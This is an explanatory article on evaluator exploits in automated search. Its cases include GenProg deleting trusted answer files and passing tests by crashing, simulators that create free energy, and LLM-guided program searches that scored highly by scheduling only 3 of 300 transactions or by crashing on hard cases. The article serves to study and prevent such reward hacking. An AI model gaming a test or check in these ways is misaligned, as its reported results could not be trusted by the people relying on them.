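Maliukov and colleagues evolved a different survivor against each past winner, so a high score meant only that a program could beat one particular rival. Besides the average result over 200 battles, the fitness function rewarded indirect signs of success. These were survival time, the number of new bytes written and the rate of writing. Writing counted because a program that writes to many addresses is more likely to hit something. The weights on these rewards were small. A program that wrote 10,000 new bytes per battle without harming its rival would gain 0.12 from that part of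 the formula, compared with 2 for winning every battle.

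## The repair program that deleted the answer files

The candidates in automated program repair are ordinary programs, which can change or delete files on the computer that tests them. One of these candidates deleted the answer files. The evolved tic-tac-toe player in Austin, by contrast, could affect its opponents only by placing stones on the board.

### How GenProg repairs a program

The candidate came from work on GenProg, a system that Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009. GenProg evolves a patch, a change to a program that removes a bug. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass and check behaviour that the patch should preserve.

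*Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) describes three kinds of mutation: deleting a statement, replacing it, or inserting another after it. The new statements always come from elsewhere in the same program, because a programmer who made a mistake in one place has often handled a similar situation correctly in another. A candidate program's fitness is a weighted sum of the tests it passes, and the tests that expose the bug usually count for more. A candidate that does not compile scores zero. The search stops when a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

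One of GenProg's early successes was fixing a bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008. The faulty code turned a count of days into a year by repeatedly subtracting the length of a year. On the last day of a leap year, 366 days were left, and the loop ran forever without subtracting anything. In *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues gave GenProg two inputs that caused the freeze and five that did not, with the correct year for each. After one generation, a candidate handled one of the freezing inputs but only one of the five ordinary ones. By the sixth generation, after 42 seconds of searching, its descendant passed all the tests.

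### The missing target files

Weimer's 2013 keynote slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, briefly describe the deletion, which happened during work on assembly code and binaries, the low-level forms of a program that a compiler produces. The tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted output. GenProg's "fix" was to delete the trusted file and output nothing.

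In a more detailed account by Lehman and colleagues, who include Weimer, Forrest and Eric Schulte, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output differed little from the target text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect fitness. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still clearly broken. One had deleted all the target files when it ran.

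Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010) by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer as their source, but it does not mention the deletion. Its fitness function also counts passed tests instead of measuring differences, so the incident may belong to a related experiment that the team never wrote up.

The 2010 paper shows how a candidate program could delete the answer files. GenProg copied, deleted and swapped assembly instructions without safety checks, so a candidate could run almost any code. Some candidates ignored the standard signals to terminate. Schulte and colleagues left two programs out of the experiment because the test setup did not isolate badly behaved candidates well enough. They ran the candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one but not answer files stored inside it with the candidates.

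Neither account identifies the instruction that deleted the files. The assembly version of GenProg only rearranged existing instructions, so the original program probably contained code for deleting or overwriting a file, and a mutation made that code act on the wrong file.

### How a missing file can count as a match

The original test code is not in either account. The following pseudocode is an illustration of how a comparison can fail open:

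```
function difference(output_file, target_file):
    output = lines of output_file   // empty list if the file is missing
    target = lines of target_file   // empty list if the file is missing
    errors = 0
    for i from 1 to length(target):     // length 0: the loop never runs
        if output[i] is missing or output[i] != target[i]:
            errors = errors + 1
    return errors                       // 0, a perfect match
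```

If the target file has 100 lines and a candidate gets 60 of them right, the function returns 40. If another program then deletes the target file, the function returns 0 both for the same candidate and for one that prints nonsense, because there are no target lines to check.

If the test instead checked whether the two files were identical, a missing target would match only an empty output. This fits Weimer's slide, on which the program both deleted the file and output nothing. It would explain the other candidates' perfect scores only if they also printed nothing. If they printed something, the comparison must have ignored their output, as the pseudocode does.

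The same mistake is easy to make with standard tools. The Unix command `diff` prints the differences between two files to standard output and error messages to standard error. If a file is missing, a script that counts the lines in standard output finds none and records a difference of zero.

### A score that no longer depended on the candidate

All the candidates shared the answer files, so a single program that deleted them changed the scores of every candidate the evaluator tested after it, even those with no unusual code. Each of Feldt's brake controllers, by contrast, had to trigger the numerical fault itself to get a perfect score.

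If every candidate had a perfect score, the search would either stop and report a repair or choose parents at random. Schulte and colleagues used populations of 40 and tournaments of three. If all 40 scores differ and the same candidate can be drawn more than once, the best candidate wins 7.3 per cent of tournaments and the worst wins one in 64,000. When all the scores are perfect, each candidate has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning a tournament.

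The program that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others, so selection did not favor its code. The deletion took only one unlucky mutation. It is therefore a little misleading to say that evolution learned to delete the answers. Removing that program from the population would not have helped, because the files would still have been missing. Even a new search from scratch would have started with perfect scores.

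GenProg's developers added a check that could catch this kind of deletion. Before a search, it confirms that the original program passes the ordinary tests and fails the ones that expose the bug. If the target files were missing, the unrepaired program would pass every test, so the check would fail. Weimer calls this check the team's "earliest concession to reality" but does not say whether it was in place when the deletion happened.

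The answer files have to be somewhere the candidate cannot change them. Restoring them before each run would not have solved the problem, because a candidate could delete the fresh copies before the comparison, and then it alone would get the perfect score. Selection would then spread its code through the population.

Other candidates damaged the computer they shared with the evaluator. Weimer lists some that killed the command shell that had started them, and others that used up memory until Linux began killing processes, including GenProg itself. Some emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. These failures were easier to notice than the deletion because they did not look like success.

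### Empty lists, sleeping programs and misread crashes

In two other GenProg cases, the programs produced no result, and the evaluator had no rule for that. These cases were milder because each program affected only its own evaluation.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted because it has no items out of order. Requiring at least one item would not have been enough, since a one-item list is also always sorted. A complete test also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair.

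In another project, the evaluator limited each candidate's processor time to catch infinite loops. Some candidates slept forever and never reached the limit, because a sleeping program does no computation. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

It is less clear that sleeping earned a good score. Lehman and colleagues present it as GenProg's response to the limit, and *Automated Program Repair*, a University of Michigan software engineering lecture, gives it as an example of optimizing the metric. But Weimer's 2013 slides list it under problems of isolation, with the programs that killed the shell and sent the emails. None of the three gives the sleeping programs' fitness. A program that never finishes can't pass a test that waits for its output, so sleeping may only have been better than looping forever.

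A crash could also count as a success. GenProg's own code and the test software for PHP, a programming language, disagreed about how to read the status number that Unix returns when a program ends. Unix puts the exit code in the upper eight bits of a 16-bit number and records a crash in the lower bits. Weimer does not give the exact error, but a script that looked only at the upper bits would produce these results:

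| How the program ends | Unix status | Upper eight bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, exit code 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Normally, exit code 1 | 256 | 1 | Fail |
| Crash from a memory access error | 11 | 0 | Pass |

GenProg's "fix" for the PHP bug was a program that always crashed. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. Ordinary test suites often fail this check because, according to the University of Michigan lecture, the people who write them assume that developers are reasonable. A human programmer asked to fix a sorting bug would be unlikely to submit a program that prints nothing.

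### Patches that passed the tests without repairing the program

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues investigated how often GenProg's scores were wrong by examining the patches from an experiment in which it had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches produced the correct output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts had ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, which normally means success.

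That left 18 bugs with patches that really passed the tests. Qi and colleagues judged that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of them. GenProg had often found several patches for the same bug, so 110 patches passed in total, and 104 of those only removed some of the program's functionality. Some patches removed useful features or introduced new security holes.

GenProg's first repair of a web server had been similarly flawed. The bug was in the code that handles POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg removed the POST feature, and the server still passed the five ordinary tests because they only fetched pages. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a good repair.

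Qi and colleagues also built a tool called Kali that could only remove functions. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases. When they corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. A correct patch may have been outside the range of changes GenProg could make. The fitness function also gave little guidance, because most of the bugs had only one failing test. The original program already passed all the others, so no intermediate score could show that a candidate was getting closer to a repair.

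The GenProg team had reported better results from its own checks. Forrest and colleagues sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to repaired web servers and detected no new errors. Le Goues and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the patches for an earlier set of 16 programs appeared acceptable when inspected manually. Qi and colleagues disagreed about the early work too, judging the patches for nine of 11 bugs in the first two GenProg papers incorrect. Random requests are effective for finding crashes, but they can miss a lost feature if nobody has specified what the server should return.

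Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept in their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, that tests describe only part of what a program should do. Researchers now call a patch overfitted if it passes the tests it was evolved on but doesn't work more generally. They detect overfitting with extra tests withheld from the search, random inputs, and comparison with the developer's own fix. But extra tests would not have caught the file deletion if their own answers had been in a folder that the candidate programs could change.

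Le Goues and colleagues argue that requiring a patch to match the developer's fix exactly is too strict. One GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, limited a request code to 127 values, which the developer's fix did not. The software defines only 30 such codes, so the two versions behave identically in practice. The researchers also argue that removing a function can be acceptable in an emergency. In a trial with recorded web traffic, a patch that closed a security hole in PHP also disabled part of its text replacement function, but this had no statistically detectable effect on the responses.

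They originally planned to show patches to developers as suggestions, which makes a wrong patch less harmful. They cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's odds of fixing a bug. Overfitted suggestions reduced those odds, but by a smaller amount.

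## Physical simulations that gave out unlimited energy

A simulated molecule or swimming creature is scored using formulas that only approximate physics. In reality, conservation of energy limits how fast a body can move and how tightly atoms can bind. A simulation has those limits only if its formulas and arithmetic preserve them. Feldt's simulator failed to account for a force. Other simulators have created energy from nothing, and searches have found candidates that scored well by using it.

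### Carbon atoms at a single point

William Punch of Michigan State University worked with physicists who hoped to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. Atoms tend to settle where their energy is lowest, so the search used energy as the fitness, with lower values better. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found very low-energy structures that had all their atoms at the same point in space.

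When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the violation. The physicists changed the model to prevent overlapping atoms, but the next search found solutions with excellent energies that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Punch co-signed this account, but it is only a paragraph long, has no date, and does not name the energy formula or the second law. *Conformation of an ideal bucky ball molecule by genetic algorithm* (Cherba, Punch and colleagues, 2005) addresses a similar problem using data on the distances between pairs of atoms, but no source connects that work with the failed collaboration. A score that measures the fit to known distances cannot improve beyond a perfect match. A structure with every atom at one point would fit badly, since all its distances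 are zero.

Genetic algorithms have also found the buckyball by minimizing energy from random starting positions, so the collapse is not inevitable. Whether it happens depends on what the energy formula returns for atoms closer together than real atoms ever get.

### An energy formula without a floor

The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms at distance $r$, shows how the collapse can happen:

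$$V(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}$$

The first term is the repulsion between atoms whose electron clouds overlap, and the second is a weaker attraction that acts over longer distances. As the distance between the atoms shrinks to zero, the repulsion rises only to $A$, while the attraction grows without limit.

Wahlen and Rieger, in *Molecular dynamics simulation of aging in amorphous silica*, list the constants for silica, the material of quartz and ordinary sand. For two oxygen atoms, $A$ is 1,388.773 electronvolts, $B$ is 2.76 per ångström and $C$ is 175 electronvolts times ångströms to the sixth power. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Their model, BKS, also includes the electric force between the atoms, which for two oxygens adds about 20.7/$r$ to the energy.

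| Distance (Å) | Repulsion (eV) | Attraction (eV) | Buckingham energy (eV) | With electric force (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 2.0 | 5.6 | −2.7 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| 1.5 | 22.1 | −15.4 | 6.7 | 20.6 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | −175 | −87.1 | −66.4 |
| 0.5 | 349 | −11,200 | −10,851 | −10,809 |
| 0.1 | 1,054 | −175 million | −175 million | −175 million |

The electric repulsion grows much more slowly than the attraction as the distance shrinks, so it does not prevent the collapse. At a distance of exactly zero, the Buckingham formula gives minus infinity, the best energy possible. With the electric force included, the computer subtracts one infinity from another and gets NaN.

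Physicists can use such a formula for years without trouble. As two oxygen atoms approach each other, their energy rises to a peak at 1.4387 ångströms and then plunges, but few atoms in an ordinary simulation get past the peak. *Search for a liquid-liquid critical point in models of silica* (2014) reports that atoms come close enough to fuse only above about 5,000 kelvin, and calls this fusion an artifact of the model. *Fragile-to-strong transition in liquid silica* (2016) found that even at 10,000 kelvin, only 0.50 per cent of the atoms were in the region where the formula needed correction.

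An evolutionary search can place atoms anywhere, so it doesn't have to climb the energy barrier to get past it. If 60 atoms are scattered at random in a cube 10 ångströms wide, six or seven pairs on average will be less than 1 ångström apart. Under the Buckingham formula, selection would favour structures with such close pairs from the first generation. After that, each small move closer would lower the energy further. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, and bringing every pair together means putting all the atoms at one point.

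This would explain Punch's result, but the Buckingham potential is only an example, since his formula is unknown. Other faults could have had the same effect. For instance, the program might have skipped pairs at zero distance to avoid dividing by zero, or credited each atom with an unlimited number of bonds to close neighbours.

The usual fix is to replace the formula at short distances. Wahlen and Rieger used a spring-like repulsion inside the peak and expected little effect on their results, because so few pairs reached that region. *Machine Learning Forcefield for Silicate Glasses* (2019) calls the problem the "Buckingham catastrophe" and adds a strong extra repulsion to prevent it. The researchers tuned other parts of the formula automatically but kept this term fixed, which was sensible because the automatic search might have weakened it.

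A repair that works in an ordinary simulation may still fail in a search. *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025) gives the short-range energy as $100(r - 1.43869)^2$ for two oxygens. This is zero at the distance where it joins the original formula, which gives about 20.9 electronvolts there. The jump doesn't affect how the atoms move, because their motion depends on the slope of the energy, which is zero on both sides. But a search that ranked structures by this energy would lower it by about 20.9 electronvolts each time it moved a pair of oxygens just inside the join. The printed formula probably just omits a constant, and the omission would be harmless in the simulation it was written for.

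An evolutionary search can also avoid the problem by rejecting any structure with two atoms closer than a set minimum, before it calculates the energy. This works for any energy formula, as long as the evaluator gives rejected structures the worst score.

### Swimming creatures that gained energy from rounding off time

Some of Karl Sims's virtual creatures scored well at walking by falling over, and some gained free energy in water by exploiting errors in his simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first used Euler's method to calculate motion, which worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when the creatures moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and swam at unrealistic speeds. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also presents video outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating".

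Euler's method divides time into short steps and treats velocity and force as constant during each one. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the length of a time step and $\omega$ a number that grows with the frequency of the swing. Each step calculates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x$$

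The energy of the weight is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Substituting the new values gives

$$(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + hv)^2 = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

because the two terms containing $xv$ cancel. The energy should stay constant, but every step multiplies it by $1 + (\omega h)^2$. Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, derives the same factor. For a pendulum, IPPP Durham's *Harmonic motion* shows that the energy rises at every step, however short the step is.

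With $\omega h$ at 0.1, each step adds 1 per cent to the energy, so a thousand steps multiply it by about 21,000. The weight then swings about 145 times as far as at the start. The next table shows the same spring over the same simulated time, about 16 full swings, with different step lengths.

| $\omega h$ | Number of steps | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | about 150 |
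| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | about 2 × 10^19 |

Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time. Faster motion makes the error much worse. If the frequency doubles while the step length stays the same, each step adds 4 per cent, and a thousand steps multiply the energy by about 10^17. A search for fast swimmers would therefore favour rapid twitching.

The creatures were not simple springs, so these figures don't measure how much energy they gained. Two features of the system Sims eventually published may explain why small parts were useful. A muscle's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two parts it joined, so a tiny flipper on a big body could have a very strong muscle. Water resistance was proportional to surface area and speed, and small parts have a lot of surface for their mass.

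That resistance can add energy under Euler's method. If the drag on a part is $c$ times its velocity and its mass is $m$, each step of length $h$ multiplies the velocity by $1 - hc/m$. When $hc/m$ is 0.5, the part loses half its speed at each step. When it is 3, the part reverses direction and doubles its speed at each step, so after ten steps it is moving 1,024 times as fast. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the swimmers gained energy from drag, springs or some other part of the calculation.

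The semi-implicit version of Euler's method, which Roussel also describes, stops the spring's energy from growing steadily. It makes a small change, calculating the new position first and using it to calculate the new velocity. With $\omega h$ at 0.1, the energy never rises more than about 11 per cent above its starting value, however long the simulation runs. Sims used a more elaborate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. He warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by round-off.

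Calculating motion more accurately does not correct errors in how a simulator handles collisions. Some of Sims's jumping creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together. In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out with a force that sent the robots drifting quickly across the floor.

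The extra energy depends strongly on the length of the simulator's time step. In a step of length $h$, a cell moving down at speed $v$ can travel $vh$ into the ground before the simulator checks for a collision. If the ground then acts as a spring of stiffness $k$, it holds up to $\frac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$ of energy that nothing supplied, so doubling the time step can quadruple the gain. The robots' bodies also determined the time step, so selection could make the simulator less accurate. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

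Taylor and Massey had similar trouble when they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Some creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had already tried to limit the forces on the joints, and they then counted the engine's warnings during each test and stopped the simulation if a creature caused too many or moved so fast that it must have exploded. Without this check, an exploding body could score well in a search that rewards movement. A creature that stays below the warning limit can still keep some of the energy it gains from numerical errors.

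### The cartwheeling cheetah

Twenty years later, a simulated cheetah moved so fast that it broke MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many researchers used to compare learning methods. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues described this in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They were tuning an agent that learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan. Its hyperparameters, the settings that control learning and planning, included the learning rate and how many steps ahead to plan.

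In the HalfCheetah task, the agent controls a simple animal meant to run to the right as fast as possible. It receives a reward at each step based on forward speed, and its return is the sum of these rewards over 1,000 steps. Some of the tuned agents did cartwheels instead of running. In one experiment, the best five averaged a return of around 50,000, or 50 per step. If the simulator's units are metres and seconds, that is about 180 kilometres per hour. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the tuned settings separately, HalfCheetah returns were about ten times those from settings an expert had chosen by hand.

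Some runs were so fast that MuJoCo stopped with an overflow error. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reproduce a warning of a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in the acceleration after 40.42 seconds of simulated time in their blog post about the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*. This failure was visible, whereas the Q\*bert score counter rolled over without an error.

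Feldt's brake controllers got their high scores from the numerical fault itself, but the cheetah was already moving very fast when its calculation overflowed, and the error stopped its training. It is less clear whether the speed before the failure was physically possible. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that let the speed rise "up to infinity", while Lambert and colleagues describe a successful gait that became too fast for the simulator.

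An energy check could help settle this. On level ground, the cheetah's kinetic energy should not exceed the work done by its motors plus any energy it had at the start. Neither account reports such a check. Lambert and colleagues took the result as evidence that existing methods could perform much better than expected. Without an energy check, the highest HalfCheetah returns are weak evidence for that claim. It may still be true, and the tuning also improved returns on another task, Hopper, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

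The 50,000 average came from population-based training, a form of evolutionary search that changes hyperparameters while the agents learn. Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents this way, replacing those in the bottom fifth every five trials with copies of agents from the top fifth. Most copies then received small changes to their settings, and the rest drew new settings at random. Each copy kept the original's trained neural network, so once one agent had learned to roll, others could start with that skill. When copies did not also receive the data the original had learned from, performance fell by 25 per cent in one HalfCheetah experiment and 75 per cent in another.

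A variant that frequently returned agents to earlier, better versions reliably produced fast running but kept the cheetah from learning to roll, which scores much higher. The cartwheel begins with a stumble that lowers the score at first, and this variant replaced the agents that stumbled. In an experiment on the planning settings, most of its agents finished with a score of about 10,000.

Population-based training was not essential, however. When Zhang and colleagues tuned all the settings together, population-based training did worse on HalfCheetah than random search and Hyperband, a method that tries many settings briefly and continues with the best. They suggest that evolutionary methods may need more computing power to tune many settings at once. The rolling gait seems to have depended on finding good settings and allowing some stumbles, which other methods could also do.

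### Solar panels that floated and overlapped

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) searched for solar structures that collect more sunlight than a flat panel on the same area of roof. The search had problems with both missing constraints and coarse simulation. In their system, ERA, a language model rewrites a program that generates a structure, and a simulator scores the result. ERA organizes its candidate programs as a tree instead of a population.

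Each structure was scored by the electricity it would generate in Boston on 21 June. Every six simulated minutes, the program traced rays from small patches of each panel towards the sun to see whether another panel blocked the light. The first search found designs that scored about four times as high as a flat panel, but some of their panels had nothing holding them up.

A floating panel does not violate the laws of optics, and the evaluator had no rule that a structure must stand up. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in which an evolved lens system performed twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

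Floating alone cannot explain the fourfold score, however, if the panels stayed inside the permitted box and the flat panel covered its base. No structure can absorb more sunlight than enters the box around it. With Brenner and colleagues' formula for the strength of sunlight, about 1.17 times as much light enters through the sides of a cube over the day as through its top. The flat panel absorbs about 84 per cent of the light that falls on it and reflects the rest. A perfect absorber that filled the cube would therefore collect

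$$\frac{1 + 1.17}{0.84} \approx 2.6$$

times as much energy as the flat panel. The box was 20 metres wide, and Brenner and colleagues give its height as 10 metres in one place and 20 in another. At 10 metres, the maximum is only about 1.9 times the flat panel. The simulator must have counted some light more than once, or some panels must have been outside the box, unless the comparison used a smaller flat panel. An evaluator with this ceiling built in would have flagged the score before anyone looked at the design.

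For the first repair, Google's coding agent Antigravity proposed testing whether every panel was connected to the ground. The test starts with the panels that touch the ground and moves to any panel that shares a corner with one already reached. If any panels are never reached, the structure gets a heavy penalty. This rules out floating parts but does not test strength, so a large panel hanging from one corner could still pass.

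The next search returned high-scoring designs made of stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The gaps between them were so small that the ray-tracing program did not treat some panels as obstacles. Light passed through these panels, so several could collect the same ray. Five stacked sheets that each received full sunlight would appear to generate five times as much energy as one. The second repair penalized overlapping panels.

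Besides these two rounds of repair, Brenner and colleagues mention designs that placed panels outside the permitted box to avoid shadows, but they do not say when this happened or whether it needed a separate round. Antigravity helped find the faults and wrote the patches, while a human expert guided the search. Punch's collaborators had given up after their first repair exposed another fault. A coding agent makes it easier to keep going, although someone still has to recognize that a high score is false.

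After the repairs, the search produced connected structures with much lower yields. The simulated versions were only a few centimetres wide, so the energies were small.

| Structure | Panel area compared with base | Daily energy (mWh) | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 | 1.00 |
| High Table | up to 3 | 2,012 | 1.99 |
| Open Cube, designed by people | 5 | 2,265 | 2.24 |
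| South-facing cavity | up to 5 | 2,331 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | up to 20 | 2,314 | 2.29 |

All of these results are below the theoretical limit of about 2.6 for a cube. The best new design beat the human-designed Open Cube by only 2.9 per cent for the same panel area. Allowing four times as much area gave no further gain, which Brenner and colleagues attribute to panels shading one another. The limit also helps to explain the lack of gain, because the south-facing cavity already collected about nine-tenths of the maximum and left little light for extra panels.

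## Systems programs scored high for skipped work and crashed tests

Computer scientists also apply the kind of search that produced the solar-panel designs to the software that runs data centres, where the score usually depends on time or cost. A program can reduce either by skipping part of the job, and in 2025 and 2026 several teams found that their evaluators gave high scores to programs that did this.

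### How a language model replaces random mutation

In language-model program search, a language model writes changed programs, and an evolutionary search scores and selects them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, divide the loop into five parts. One part writes a prompt from the problem statement, background and a few earlier programs. A language model responds with a new program or an edit to an old one. The evaluator runs the result on a fixed set of workloads, a store keeps the program with its score, and a selector picks stored programs for the next prompt. OpenEvolve also divides its programs among several "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange good programs.

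GenProg moved statements around blindly, so most of its candidates were useless. A language model receives the earlier program's code, its score and often the evaluator's error messages, and it can make coordinated changes to several parts of a program at once. The search therefore needs far fewer candidates. Cheng and colleagues limited each run to 100 iterations, which typically took a few hours and cost at most $30.

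They argue that performance problems in computer systems suit this method because their solutions are easy to verify. One of their examples is checking whether a load balancer has scheduled every task it was given. That check is easy to write, but some of the evaluators researchers used for these problems omitted it.

### A schedule that left out 297 transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as the steps of a bank transfer. If two transactions need the same piece of data and at least one of them changes it, one may have to wait for the other. The total time to finish, called the makespan, therefore depends on the order in which the database runs the transactions. Cheng and colleagues used a simulator that counts one unit of time for each operation.

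Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, give the scoring formula for this task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

The makespan here is a total over several workloads. The formula does not contain the number of transactions in the schedule, so a program that leaves some out finishes sooner and scores higher. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found a program that did this. Inverting the formula gives the makespan behind each published score:

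| Schedule | Score | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| Best published algorithm, in Cheng and colleagues | 2,725 | 366 |
| Best complete schedules in Oved and colleagues | about 4,400 | about 226 |
| CORAL's result | 4,566 | 218 |
| 3 of 300 transactions, in Oved and colleagues | 21,277 | 46 |
| Empty schedule, if the evaluator accepted one | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The reward for saving time also grows as the schedule gets shorter. Cutting one unit from a makespan of 226 adds about 19 points, while cutting one from 46 adds 462. The 1 in the denominator keeps the score finite, but an empty schedule can still score more than 200 times as high as a good complete one.

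Scoring by the reciprocal of the makespan also makes genuine improvements look larger. Qu and colleagues list 4,348 as the best earlier score, which is 60 per cent above the published algorithm's 2,725, but the makespan fell by 37 per cent, from 366 to 229. This may be why Cheng and colleagues describe the improvement as 60 per cent in some places and 34 per cent in another.

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research studied whether evolution is worth the extra computation. They ran three search systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. An evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs.

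AdaEvolve's best program for transaction scheduling scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling with the same number of tokens. When Oved and colleagues ran the program again, they found that it scheduled just 3 of the 300 transactions. Omitting 99 per cent of the transactions shortened the schedule by only about 80 per cent, because transactions that do not conflict can run at the same time. The program may have scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads, which would be the smallest schedule that left no workload empty.

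This exploit produced the best program in only three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs. But in the worst of those runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all the candidates had the same score. Even a rare exploit is still a risk for a researcher who runs 40 searches and publishes the best program from any of them, because a single bad run can produce that program.

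Oved and colleagues then credited each run only with its best program that placed all 300 transactions, and applied the same rule to the independent samples. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. AdaEvolve's fell from 5.06 to 1.02, slightly below EvoX's, which stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of EvoX's winners had placed every transaction.

The audit covered the other four tasks as well:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check | Effect on the comparison |
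|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | Ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Cloudcast | False price | 2 of 113 | Ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2 per cent of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, excluded beforehand |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

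The last two are mathematical tasks, and their evaluators already checked the answers. In Cloudcast, a program plans how to copy data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from network data in the submitted plan instead of the network it had given the program. A plan could deliver all the data and still pay a fraction of the real price. Running the program again reproduced the false price exactly, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the plan's network with the original to find the fault. (They could not re-run seven of the Cloudcast winners, which is why the total is 113.)

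With the exploits removed and the token budgets equal, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and search system. It won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. These figures may understate the value of evolution, because the evolved scores were still rising when the independent samples ran out and the comparison stopped.

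The main experiments used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction-scheduling runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked placed every transaction. A clean result with one model is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

Qu and colleagues had found that the transaction-scheduling evaluator also gave positive scores to schedules that broke the required order of conflicting reads and writes, and they changed it to score these schedules zero. That fix alone might not have caught the program with three transactions, because three transactions can be in a legal order. The evaluator also has to check that no transactions are missing.

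### Crashes left out of the average

In PRISM, another of these tasks, a program must decide which GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) should run which language models so that the load is spread evenly. The evaluator runs the program on several test cases and averages the results. According to Qu and colleagues, when the program hit an error or timed out on a case, the original evaluator moved on to the next one without recording a score.

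With a fifth case, scoring 0.1, added to the earlier example of skipped crashes, the average changes as follows when the program crashes on the hardest cases:

| Cases that crash | Scores left in the average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Worst one | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Worst two | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Worst three | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Worst four | 0.9 | 0.90 |

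A crash raises the average score whenever the lost score would have been below that average. Every additional crash in the table improves the result, so selection can favour less reliable programs gradually, without the jump that an integer overflow usually requires.

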